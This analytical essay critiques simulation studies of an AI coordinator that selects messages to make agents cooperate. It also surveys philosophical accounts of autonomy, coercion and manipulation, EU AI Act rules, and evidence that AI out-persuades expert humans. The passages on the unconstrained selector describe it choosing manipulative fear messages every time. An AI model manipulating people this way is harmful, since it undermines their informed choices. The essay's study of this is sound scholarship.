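The first simulation has 80 agents on a network in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. Each agent is a small set of numbers, not a language model. The numbers include a disposition to cooperate and a susceptibility to influence, which averages 0.55. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, proposes a message by specifying its theme, intensity and target agents. The researchers then add variants, many of which break ethical rules, to test whether a selector will choose them. Ten times during the run, the selector picks one of six candidates.

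De Curtò and de Zarzà compare three selectors:

- The unconstrained selector picks whichever message it expects to increase cooperation most.
- The naive selector first rejects messages that appeal to fear, make exaggerated or misleading claims, or have an intensity above 0.8. It then picks the most intense message left.
- The governed selector applies the same rules, then weighs the expected cooperation against the risk of manipulation and the pressure on autonomy. The governed condition also cuts the dose of each message by 30 per cent and makes its effect fade faster.

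The unconstrained selector chose a fear message all ten times, while the other two selectors always chose a moral appeal. The language model consistently proposed factual moral appeals, so the fear messages came from variants the researchers had added. The simulation is therefore evidence of what a selector does when manipulative messages are available, but it doesn't measure how often this model would write them.

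A message adds to the exposure of the agents that receive it. Exposure then spreads along the network's links and fades over time. An agent's chance of cooperating rises with its exposure multiplied by its susceptibility. If *q* is the average of this product across the population, autonomy retention is

*A* = 1 − 0.18*q*.

The same quantity therefore raises cooperation and lowers autonomy, so no message in this model can make agents more cooperative without reducing their autonomy, whatever the message contains. The simulation can show how much exposure each selector produces, but it can't show that exposure undermines autonomy, because the formula already assumes that it does.

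In the main run, the governed selector had a cooperation rate of 0.770, against 0.873 for the unconstrained selector. Autonomy was 0.985 against 0.867, and the ECS was 0.741 against 0.645. The researchers then ran the simulation with five different random seeds, the starting values that determine its chance events. The averages follow, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Unconstrained | Naive | Governed |
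|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.860 (0.847–0.872) | 0.795 (0.787–0.804) | 0.761 (0.753–0.768) |
| Autonomy | 0.892 (0.877–0.905) | 0.965 (0.962–0.967) | 0.989 (0.988–0.990) |
| Integrity | 0.965 (0.961–0.968) | 0.988 (0.988–0.989) | 0.997 (0.996–0.997) |
| Fairness | 0.879 (0.863–0.893) | 0.958 (0.953–0.962) | 0.983 (0.982–0.984) |
| ECS | 0.650 (0.633–0.669) | 0.726 (0.717–0.737) | 0.737 (0.730–0.744) |

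The main run's cooperation and autonomy figures lie just outside these intervals for both the governed and the unconstrained selector, although the paper states that all of the main run's figures lie within them. This doesn't change the ranking, but the main run slightly overstates how much autonomy is lost under the unconstrained selector. Every governed run scored higher than every unconstrained run on autonomy, integrity, fairness and the ECS. After a correction for 15 comparisons, the differences didn't meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, but with only five runs on each side, no difference, however large, could have met it.

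Solving the autonomy formula for *q* gives about 0.08 for the governed main run and 0.74 for the unconstrained one. So the governed agents kept more autonomy in the sense that they received about a ninth as much influence, weighted by susceptibility. Some of this reduction came from the smaller dose and faster fading, which would have raised the autonomy score even if the governed selector had chosen the same fear messages.

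The size of the governed selector's lead depends heavily on the coefficient of 0.18. If we leave out autonomy and multiply the other three factors, the governed selector scores about 0.752 in the main run and the unconstrained one about 0.743, so the lead shrinks from 0.096 to 0.009. Each 0.1 added to the coefficient adds about 0.05 to the lead. De Curtò and de Zarzà tested how sensitive their results were to four other parameters, such as how fast exposure spreads and fades, and the ranking held throughout. But they didn't report varying this coefficient, and a simulation of this kind can't establish what its value should be.

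The governed selector would still beat the unconstrained one with any positive coefficient, but on the five-seed averages it would fall behind the naive selector if the coefficient were below about 0.07. The paper concludes that rules alone are insufficient and that a selector also needs to weigh the messages that pass them. The evidence for this is weak, since the ECS intervals of the governed and naive selectors overlap.

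### A simulation with language-model agents

Two months later, *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026) replaced the numerical agents with 30 agents that use a language model to react to messages. Each has one of six personalities, such as idealist, skeptic or opportunist. They play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 50 rounds, using the same payoffs as in the coordinator example. Every five rounds, the coordinator sends a message to six agents.

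An agent's move is decided in three steps:

1. A formula gives the agent a starting chance of cooperating, based on its disposition, its neighbours' behaviour, its payoffs and whether others have exploited it.
2. If the agent receives a message, the language model plays its personality and rates how far the message shifts its willingness to cooperate, from −0.30 to +0.30. It also reports whether the message persuaded it.
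3. The program reduces this shift according to the agent's resistance, which averages about 0.3, and adds the result to the starting chance. It then decides at random, using that chance, whether the agent cooperates.

The language model never chooses whether to cooperate. The steps are separate because training tends to make chatbots so cooperative that cooperation rates would hardly vary if the model chose.

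Autonomy retention now depends on how the recipients respond:

*A* = 1 − 0.35*p* − 0.15*b*

Here *p* is the persuasion rate and *b* is the backlash rate. The program records a backlash whenever a message lowers an agent's willingness to cooperate by more than 0.05. Integrity is 1 for a factual message, 0.2 for an exaggerated one and 0 for a misleading one. Fairness is 1 minus the gap between the cooperation rates of well-connected and poorly connected agents.

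The table gives averages for the last 20 rounds of the main run. De Curtò and colleagues don't list the persuasion rates, but the autonomy formula implies them. (The factors multiply to slightly more than the reported ECS, presumably because the researchers calculated the score for each round before averaging.)

| | Governed | Naive | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.277 |
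| Autonomy | 0.728 | 0.708 | 0.856 |
| Integrity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.848 |
| ECS | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0 |
| Backlash rate | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Implied persuasion rate | 64% | 71% | 23% |

Manipulation no longer produced more cooperation. The unconstrained selector's messages often backfired, and the agents that received them cooperated slightly less. The difference averaged 0.018 over five seeds, with an interval from −0.024 to 0.057, so it may be due to chance.

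The backlash is also hard to interpret. The program labelled governed messages as approved by the community and fear or misleading messages as urgent warnings, so the agents may have reacted to the labels as well as to the messages. The prompt also described a negative shift as a sign that a message had backfired because it "felt manipulative", so it linked backlash to manipulation before the agents read any messages.

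The governed and naive selectors did about equally well, with no significant difference on any measure over five seeds. De Curtò and colleagues concluded that the rules accounted for nearly all of the effect. This undercuts the March paper's claim that rules alone are insufficient, at least for agents of this kind.

### The autonomy paradox

The agents kept more autonomy when the coordinator could manipulate them freely, scoring 0.856, against 0.728 otherwise. De Curtò and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. The result held over five seeds, with averages of 0.842 (0.821–0.862) and 0.725 (0.690–0.761). A single run with 100 agents gave the same gap as those averages, 0.117.

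Autonomy was lower under the governed selector because the persuasion rate was higher. It fell short of 1 by 0.272, of which backlash accounts for 0.15 × 0.317, or about 0.048. Dividing the remaining 0.224 by 0.35 gives a persuasion rate of 64 per cent. Under the unconstrained selector, the shortfall was 0.144, of which backlash accounts for 0.065. Dividing the remaining 0.079 by 0.35 gives a persuasion rate of 23 per cent.

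The governed agents scored lower mostly because they were persuaded by messages that complied with a ban on fear, exaggeration and misleading claims. This persuasion accounted for over four-fifths of their measured loss of autonomy. The unconstrained agents scored higher because they were harder to convince, even though more of them recoiled.

De Curtò and colleagues' formula counts any large shift caused by a message, in either direction, as a departure from what the agent would have done autonomously. They conclude that resisting manipulation can protect an agent's own decisions but can't make the message honest. Designers should therefore filter messages before sending them rather than rely on agents to defend themselves.

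The result gives that advice little support, though the advice may still be sound. The study defines integrity by the type of message, so its conclusion that agents can't restore integrity by resisting follows from the definition, whatever the agents did. The effect of the manipulation on the agents' behaviour is a better test of whether they can defend themselves, and that effect seems to have been very small.

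The paradox also casts doubt on whether this formula measures autonomy in the philosophical sense. An agent that changes its mind after considering a good reason still governs its choices by its own judgement. The governed agents may not have done this, since the messages were persuasive appeals of two or three sentences and may have contained little evidence. But the formula would give the same result if the evidence had been excellent. Autonomy retention would be 0.65 if the coordinator convinced every agent with true evidence that its neighbours reciprocate, but 0.85 if it raised a false alarm and every agent recoiled.

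The treatment of backlash is easier to defend, because the study records backlash only when an agent becomes less willing to cooperate. An agent that sees through a false alarm and ignores it is exercising its judgement, and it would be odd to say it has lost autonomy. But someone who does the opposite of whatever he is told is also under another person's influence. The group's July paper models backlash on psychological reactance, in which people who feel manipulated turn against what the manipulator wants. A small penalty for such reactions is reasonable, but it is less clear why the penalty for honest persuasion should be more than twice as large.

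The wording of the question about persuasion is also a problem. In the prompt, "persuaded" means that the message "meaningfully" affected the agent. An agent repelled by the message could therefore truthfully answer yes, and some agents may count towards both rates.

### When honest persuasion lowers the score

The penalty for persuasion would give a coordinator that wanted a high ECS a reason not to convince anyone. Suppose the governed coordinator persuades another 10 per cent of its recipients, who would otherwise have been unmoved. Autonomy falls from 0.728 to 0.693, so cooperation must rise from 0.300 to about 0.315 to keep the score the same. But recipients make up only a fifth of the population, so the coordinator has persuaded only another 2 per cent of all agents. A message can raise an agent's chance of cooperating by at most 0.30, which limits the direct gain in cooperation to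 0.006. Successful honest persuasion therefore lowers the score unless other agents imitate the new cooperators enough to more than double this gain.

A coordinator that sent no messages might score higher still, because its agents would have full autonomy and nobody would have misled them. If fairness stayed at the governed level of 0.823, this population would match the governed ECS of 0.176 with only about 21 per cent of its members cooperating. None of the study's main conditions left the whole population without messages, but the skeptics happened to receive none, and they ended up cooperating about 24 per cent of the time. A whole population might cooperate more, since the model gives skeptics a lower disposition to cooperate than most of the other personalities. However, the skeptics may have copied neighbours who did receive messages.

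The same penalty affects an experiment in which de Curtò and colleagues varied the agents' average resistance from 0.10 to 0.70. The governed ECS rose from 0.174 to 0.183. The researchers interpret this as evidence that governance and resistance complement each other, because resistant agents distinguish more sharply between honest and manipulative messages. But governed cooperation fell from 0.305 to 0.292, and backlash against honest messages rose from 26 to 32 per cent, while backlash against manipulative messages hardly changed, from 47 to 46 per cent. If fairness stayed roughly constant, as they suppose, the score can have risen only because honest messages persuaded fewer agents. This is consistent with agents becoming harder to persuade of anything.

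### Trading autonomy for cooperation

De Curtò and de Zarzà say that multiplying the factors ensures that cooperation achieved through manipulation is penalised. Their own figures show that a gain in cooperation can easily offset that penalty. In the March main run, the unconstrained selector lowered autonomy by 12 per cent compared with the governed one but raised cooperation by 13 per cent, so the product of the two factors was almost the same, at 0.757 for the unconstrained selector and 0.758 for the governed one. The governed selector scored higher overall because it also did better on fairness and, to a lesser extent, on integrity.

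A product rules out such a trade only when a factor reaches zero, and autonomy can't reach zero in either study. In the second formula, autonomy would still be 0.5 even if every recipient were both persuaded and repelled, and it can't fall below 0.65 if each recipient can be only one or the other. In the first study, exposure is at most 5. With that exposure and the average susceptibility of 0.55, *q* is 2.75 and autonomy is about 0.5.

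If truth and fairness both receive maximum scores, a population of 80 agents who all cooperate after a coordinator has maximized their exposure would have an ECS of about 0.505. If the agents decided entirely for themselves and half of them cooperated, the ECS would be 0.5. Someone who regards autonomy as a condition of worthwhile cooperation could not accept this ranking. De Curtò and de Zarzà could avoid it by letting the autonomy score fall to zero when influence is strongest, but they would then have to say what kind of influence leaves an agent with no autonomy.

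One published autonomy score is below these limits. It comes from a version of de Curtò and colleagues' second study that they ran for comparison with "idealized" agents, which are numerical like those in the first study. This version showed no paradox. Autonomy fell from 0.936 under the governed selector to 0.322 under the unconstrained one, while cooperation rose from 0.728 to 0.922.

The second formula can't produce 0.322, because its minimum is 0.5. The first could produce it only with a *q* of about 3.77, well above the 2.75 that agents of average susceptibility reach at maximum exposure in the first study. The paper doesn't specify which formula applies to the idealized agents. It may be the first, with a higher limit on exposure or more susceptible agents, or it may be a third formula. Either formula could produce the governed figure of 0.936, so that figure doesn't show which one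 was used. Until this is clear, we can't compare the idealized agents' autonomy with that of the language-model agents, or conclude that using a language model reversed the result.

### Truth enters only through integrity

Neither autonomy formula accounts for whether the message is true. The first depends on exposure and susceptibility, and the second on whether the recipients were persuaded or repelled. A lie therefore gets the same autonomy score as a well-supported warning if both reach the same agents and have the same effect.

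A defender could reply that truth has its own factor, so including it under autonomy would count it twice. This is a reasonable way to design a score, and it makes some sense of the first formula, which would reflect that a person bombarded with accurate messages may have less chance to think for herself. But the score's treatment of manipulation then depends largely on integrity, which the two studies handle very differently.

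The two studies use the same acronym for scores that treat lies very differently. In the first, the unconstrained selector chose manipulative fear messages every time, yet integrity averaged 0.965, so lies reduced the score by less than 4 per cent. In the second, the category "misleading" sets integrity to zero, which makes the whole score zero whatever the other factors are.

De Curtò and colleagues tested how much their result depends on this rule by recalculating the five-seed scores in several ways.

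| How the score is calculated | Governed lead over unconstrained |
|---|---|
| Product, with misleading messages scoring 0 for integrity | +0.153 |
| Product, with misleading messages scoring 0.3 | +0.111 |
| Product, with misleading messages scoring 0.5 | +0.076 |
| Simple average of the four factors | +0.210 |
| Product without integrity | −0.012 |

The governed selector leads under any method that gives truth a substantial role. If the score leaves out integrity, the unconstrained selector leads slightly, because its advantage in autonomy outweighs its small disadvantage in cooperation. The researchers reply that leaving out integrity would mean declaring truth ethically irrelevant, which is a moral choice and not a sign that the result is fragile. They are right that we have good reason to care about truth, but the calculation also shows that the other three factors, including autonomy,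 give no reason to prefer honest messages to manipulative ones in this study.

Many of the study's replications are weaker evidence than they seem, because a rule that bans misleading messages will produce higher integrity than a selector that favors them, whichever model the agents use. The governed selector kept its lead with five language models, by 0.138 to 0.212, and on three types of network. The researchers acknowledge this limitation when they describe the headline result as a "near-deterministic scoring geometry" that arises from the difference in the messages' truthfulness.

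Setting the whole score to zero is also severe. Under the unconstrained selector, 28 per cent of the agents' moves were cooperative, compared with 30 per cent under the governed one. Each message went directly to only a fifth of the agents, and more than three-quarters of the recipients weren't persuaded. Much of the cooperation under the unconstrained selector would probably have happened without any lies, yet it adds nothing to the score. Salomone-Sehr's definition has a similar consequence, since it rules out cooperation when someone merely attempts to undermine another's agency. Both verdicts are fairer to the manipulator than to the agents who cooperated for their own reasons.

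Both studies also examine only messages, so their autonomy formulas can't measure some other kinds of pressure. If the coordinator fines agents for defecting, the fine changes their payoffs, which in the second study affect an agent's starting chance of cooperating, before any message arrives. Agents that cooperated only to escape a ruinous fine could therefore have an autonomy retention of 1, a perfect score.

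The simplest way to repair the second formula would be to stop penalising honest persuasion. The governed agents would then lose autonomy only through backlash, and their score would rise from 0.728 to about 0.95. The unconstrained agents would stay at 0.856, since the messages that persuaded them were misleading. The paradox would disappear, and the formula would be consistent with the common view that good reasons can convince people without reducing their autonomy. But the coordinator could then repeat an honest message until every agent gave in, without lowering its score. Whether those agents have lost any autonomy depends on more than whether the message was true.

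## Which kinds of influence reduce autonomy

An agent that gives in to a repeated honest message may or may not have lost some autonomy, depending on what self-government requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but disagree about why.

### Four accounts of autonomy

For Harry Frankfurt, autonomy depends on whether a person endorses the desires that move her. Such endorsement involves higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that her craving didn't move her fails to govern herself. An addict who has no objection to her craving governs herself, even if she couldn't resist it. Gerald Dworkin also started from people's ability to reflect on their desires, but he required "procedural independence", meaning that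 nobody has distorted the reflection by manipulation or deception.

The hardest case for this account is a worker whose employer has conditioned her so thoroughly that she wants to serve him and is glad that she wants to. On a strict version, she is autonomous, because it doesn't matter where her higher-order desires came from. Frankfurt later replaced the higher-order desire with an attitude of "satisfaction", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, but the worker is satisfied too. Dworkin can deny that she is autonomous, but he then has to answer the original question of which influences distort reflection.

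John Christman looks at how the person came to have the desire. On his account, a desire is her own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be reasonably rational and free of self-deception, with nothing preventing her from reflecting properly. The conditioned worker's desire is not her own if the conditioning destroyed her ability to question it.

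But people sometimes condemn the way they acquired a desire and still value it. A pianist whose father locked her in a room until she had practised might think he treated her terribly and still love playing more than anything else. Her love of music still seems to be her own. Christman later asked whether the person would feel alienated from the desire in light of its history, which gives a better answer about the pianist. It may give a worse answer about a woman raised to obey and to approve of such upbringings. He can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* suggests, that it is unclear whether victims of oppression like her could ever reflect properly.

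John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza make responsiveness to reasons a condition of moral responsibility. The process that leads someone to act must be her own, and it must allow her to recognise a suitable range of reasons for acting differently and respond to at least some of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also suggest that someone who fails this condition doesn't really govern herself. The conditioned worker fails it if nothing could persuade her to leave, however badly her employer treated her.

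This account has trouble with people who ignore good reasons when no one has influenced them. A hermit who ruins his health for a project that everyone else considers worthless still seems to govern his own life, though perhaps badly. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes a wider disagreement. Some philosophers let an autonomous person hold any values she accepts on her own, while others require that she be able to correct her values by objective standards. The account has the opposite problem with robbery, because it implies that the victim acts autonomously. Someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint is responding to an excellent reason, and would keep the wallet if she knew the gun was a toy.

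Joseph Raz adds conditions outside the person's mind. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he holds that an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He gives the example of a woman hunted by a fierce animal on an island, who lacks an adequate range of options because all her choices are about how to stay alive. Marina Oshana goes further and denies that a person is autonomous if others have the power to run his life, even if he chose this. On her view, a man who willingly becomes a slave exercises his autonomy in making that choice but is not autonomous once enslaved.

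The hard case for Oshana's view is a dissident in prison who refuses to sign a false confession. The guards control his meals, his movements and whom he may see, yet he seems to govern himself better than an official who signs whatever he is given. Oshana could reasonably answer that the dissident governs this one decision but not his life. But that answer brings autonomy close to what most writers call freedom, and the question about the coordinator concerns a single decision.

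The table applies the four accounts to the coordinator's methods.

| Method | Endorsement | History | Responsiveness to reasons | Social conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) True evidence | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| (b) False alarm | No loss for Frankfurt if the agent endorses its motive; a loss for Dworkin | Loss, if the agent would reject how it came to be afraid | Ability intact, but the reason is false | Loss, because the coordinator steers the agent |
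| (c) Fine | Loss, if the agent resents acting from this motive | Little or no loss | No loss | Loss, because the coordinator worsens its options |
| (d) Payment | No loss, unless it resents acting from this motive | No loss | No loss | No loss, if it could afford to refuse |
| (e) Voted rule | No loss, if it endorses the rule | No loss | No loss | No loss, if it had a real say |
| (f) Repeated message | Loss, if it wishes it could hold out | Loss, if it would reject being worn down | Loss, if it gives in without a new reason | Loss, if it can't get away |

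All four accounts allow true evidence, but they differ on the fine. The agent disliked losing points before the coordinator arrived, so its history gives little ground for complaint, and the fine is a genuine reason to cooperate. Two of the four accounts therefore can't easily explain what is wrong with a threat. Raz offers an explanation in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, where he says that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If he is right, an agent can lose autonomy in two different ways, and an account based only on the agent's psychology will miss the loss that coercion causes.

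### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave a list of conditions for one party's coercing another. Applied to the fine, they come to roughly this:

1. The coordinator aims to keep the agent from defecting.
2. It tells the agent that it will respond to defection in a way that makes defecting worse for the agent than cooperating.
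3. The agent believes this.
4. The agent doesn't defect, partly because it wants to avoid that response.

The payment seems to meet these conditions too. The coordinator has told the agent that it won't be paid if it defects, and the agent cooperates partly to avoid that outcome. Nozick needs a baseline to compare the threat and the offer with in order to tell them apart.

The obvious baseline is what would normally happen. This gives the expected results if the coordinator has never interfered before, but it can cause problems if the coordinator has. Suppose one coordinator has given every agent 3 points a round for years, whatever the agent did, and now announces that defectors will get nothing. Another has taken 3 points a round from every agent for years, and now announces that it will stop taking points from cooperators. The first announcement produces the same payoffs as the payment,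 and the second produces the same payoffs as the fine.

The other candidate is a moral baseline, which compares the proposal with what the agent is owed. Under the table's assumptions, nobody owes the agents a gift, nobody may take their points without authority, and an agent who votes for a rule gives the others a right to enforce it.

| Announcement | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what the agent is owed |
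|---|---|---|
| A new fine for defecting | Threat | Threat |
| A new payment for cooperating | Offer | Offer |
| The customary gift will go only to cooperators | Threat | Offer |
| The customary levy will spare cooperators | Offer | Threat |
| A new fine that the agent voted for | Threat | Not a threat |

Nozick noticed the problem with the customary levy, and illustrated it with a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. Calling this an offer merely because beatings are normal would be perverse. Nozick suggested that when what normally happens differs from what morally ought to happen, we should judge the proposal against whichever the target prefers. Under this rule the levy is a threat, but so is the plan to stop giving defectors a gift that nobody owed them.

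Frankfurt objected that the normal baseline would count a merchant who raises his prices as threatening his customers, because they end up worse off than they expected, when he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed using what would happen without the person making the proposal as the baseline instead. Without the coordinator there would be no gift and no levy, so ending the gift for defectors is an offer and sparing cooperators from the levy is a threat. This test gives the same result as the moral baseline in both cases, without requiring any judgement about rights.

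The same proposal can count as an offer by one standard and a threat by another. Suppose a man finds a stranger drowning and demands her life savings to pull her out. She would drown without him, so by Frankfurt's test he is making an offer. But if he has a duty to rescue her, he is proposing to leave her worse off than she is owed unless she pays, and many people would call that a threat.

Alan Wertheimer is the best-known defender of a moral baseline, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out that he thought several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. This seems right, because if the question is whether someone must honour a contract, it matters whether the other side had any right to apply the pressure.

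A moral baseline seems to be the wrong one for measuring how much autonomy an agent has lost. A justly convicted prisoner is as unable to leave his cell as an innocent one. An agent that was outvoted on the fine faces the same payoffs as an agent that the coordinator fines without authority, and may resent them just as much. The agent that voted for the fine differs because it helped to decide the matter, which no baseline reflects. A moral baseline also makes it circular to argue that a fine is illegitimate because it is coercive, since we would have to know that the fine was illegitimate before calling it coercive.

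A baseline also doesn't measure how serious a threat is. A fine of half a point is as clearly a threat as a fine of 300. An older tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces from Aquinas to the 1960s, accounted for seriousness better because it focused on the coercer's power to get his way however stubborn the other person was. In 1966, J. R. Lucas took imprisonment as the standard case. A fine of 3 is mild compared with imprisonment, since a stubborn agent can defect and pay it.

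Most twentieth-century writers held that offers can't coerce, but the idea that employers coerce poor workers into taking jobs led some to argue that offers can be coercive, according to *Coercive Wage Offers*. Under Raz's condition that autonomy requires adequate options, a poor worker may have little autonomy without the employer having reduced it. She lacked adequate options before he arrived, and his offer may slightly improve them even while he exploits her. If he closed the other factories before making the offer, he reduced her autonomy by closing them.

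### What makes influence manipulative

A natural definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses reason, would cover very little. It would cover subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it, because that would change what someone buys without any input from her reasoning. But it would exclude all ten tactics that open the encyclopedia's article on manipulation, because Tonya, the target in all of them, can still think about what to do. It would also exclude the coordinator's false alarm, which works only if the agent reasons that a collapse would be terrible and that cooperating would prevent it.

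Loosening the definition to cover any influence that isn't rational would make it too broad, since it would include dressing smartly for a job interview and showing graphic pictures of diseased lungs to smokers who already know the risks. Massimo Renzo's suggestion, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more promising. He thinks manipulators turn their targets' own reasoning against them, so that the targets fail to respond properly to the reasons they have. This fits the false alarm well, though it leaves open which reasons count. The agent responds badly to its reasons for scoring points, but if it also has a moral reason to help its partner, the lie may lead it to do what it ought to do.

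On the trickery account, which Robert Noggle set out in 1996 and *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong. A belief goes wrong if it is false, and a fear goes wrong if nothing frightening is happening, and Iago does both to Othello. Writers who accept the account disagree about whose standards determine what counts as going wrong. If the coordinator wrongly believes that the group is about to collapse and tells the agent so, Noggle's early version implies that the coordinator isn't manipulating anyone. But the agent acts on the same false belief as it would if the coordinator had lied, so any harm the belief does to the agent's autonomy doesn't depend on the coordinator's sincerity.

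Nagging is the standard counterexample. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening may say nothing false and stir up no misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover nagging. He now says that manipulators induce mistakes, and that people who yield to nagging make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. Cohen doubts that such pressure works this way.

One might share that doubt because of cases like the repeated message. Suppose the agent loses half a point in wasted attention with each message, and loses 2 points by cooperating once, which would stop the next five messages. Cooperating then saves it 2.5 points, more than it loses. This agent makes no mistake. It treats the messages as a small penalty, and if it has lost any autonomy, it has done so in the way a threatened agent does. Another agent might get too tired to hold on to its view that it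 should defect. Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulators can wear down people's resistance so that they form intentions at odds with their considered values. Noggle's account fits the tired agent much better than the first one.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it. Klenk rejects this definition in *(Online) Manipulation* but explains its appeal. If someone can see exactly how another person is influencing her and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong. If she goes along unwillingly, the influence looks like coercion. Defining manipulation as hidden influence distinguishes it from both cases.

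But some manipulation is completely open, and its targets know what is happening. In a case Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father Mike, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In another case, from Moti Gorin, a man competes for promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he does not hide his aim. She relapses and loses the promotion.

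One publicity test for hidden influence is whether it would still work if the target knew all about it. Alan Strudler comes close to this when he describes manipulation as working only because the person is unaware of how it works. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who defend "nudges", or gentle changes to how choices are presented, took a weaker test from John Rawls, under which a government should avoid any policy that it couldn't or wouldn't defend publicly to its own citizens.

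The false alarm fails the stronger test because the coordinator can't admit that it invented the danger and still expect the agent to worry. True evidence, the payment and the voted rule pass, but so do the fine and the repeated message. The fine works only if the agent knows about it. The stronger test therefore detects deception but not pressure. The weaker test might detect some pressure, but its result depends on what the influencer's audience will accept. A coordinator could defend a ruinous fine to a majority that wanted the minority to pay it.

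Disclosure matters even when some influence is unavoidable, as the debate over nudges shows. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients seem more willing to have it if told that 90 per cent survive than if told that 10 per cent die. Some defenders of nudges conclude that she may as well choose the wording that leads to the better decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a job applicant still isn't entitled to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes. The surgeon also has an option that the applicant lacks, which is to give both figures and say that they mean the same thing.

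Klenk sees manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants a certain result and doesn't care whether his method shows the target any reason for it. Gorin's drinker fits this description, since he would have used any method that worked. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now prefers "indifference" because "careless" made people think of someone lazy, though manipulators are often cunning and thorough.

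An advantage of this view is that it can apply to artificial systems, which may have no intentions to hide. An algorithm that tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever holds people's attention is indifferent to their reasons in the relevant sense, or its designer is. The same is true of the unconstrained selector in de Curtò and de Zarzà's simulation, which picked whichever message was predicted to raise cooperation most.

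But Mike may also be a counterexample to Klenk's view. In Barnhill's example, he thinks it is appropriate for Janice to feel very guilty. If he keeps repeating himself because he believes that her parents' fear is a strong reason to stay at home and that she hasn't grasped it, he isn't indifferent to her reasons. Yet he still seems to be manipulating her. Klenk could reply that conveying one reason doesn't take a whole weekend, so Mike must have been relying on the guilt.

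Klenk's view also describes the influencer more than the person influenced. Suppose two coordinators show an agent the same true evidence about its neighbours. One wants the agent to see why cooperating makes sense, and the other chose the evidence only because it tested well. Klenk can call the second coordinator manipulative. But in both cases the agent has the same evidence, the same chance to check it, and the same control over its choice.

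Sarah Buss argues that even clear cases of manipulation have little to do with autonomy. Manipulators usually leave the choice to their target, she says, and an autonomous person wouldn't want to be free of all manipulation, since courtship is full of it. Her first point is true of the false alarm, because the agent does choose by its own values. But the coordinator has fixed in advance which choice those values will favour, and that seems to be a real loss of control, even if it wouldn't count as one on Frankfurt's account. Her second point shows that people may accept some loss of control to get something they want more.

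Manipulation can also protect autonomy overall. For example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend plays on her emotions to stop her. Most people would forgive the friend but still think it better if he had stopped her by reminding her of her own reasons for leaving. This suggests that she loses some autonomy in the moment, even though she gains more later.

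Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The system must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

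The first ban combines several of the accounts. Subliminal techniques bypass reason, deceptive ones involve trickery, and the words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to intend the distortion. But the harm condition makes the ban much narrower than any of the philosophical accounts. If a coordinator used a false alarm to make people cooperate, and they all ended up better off, it would have deceived them and reduced their control over the decision without obviously breaking this rule. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) also leave lawful persuasion outside the ban, and distinguish it from manipulation by its transparency and respect for people's autonomy.

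### Honest persuasion that nearly always works

Transparent and respectful persuasion may still reduce autonomy if the persuader is much better at arguing than the person it talks to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current AI systems are in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again, without being told whether the partner was a human or an AI system.

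To find humans who could win, the study ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the most persuasive tenth. It also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, and paid them to prepare. The figures below show the difference, in percentage points, between each group and people who had a neutral chat about something else.

| Persuaders | Average shift towards the proposal | AI's lead over them |
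|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. The evidence that the AI outperformed them comes only from the second experiment. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

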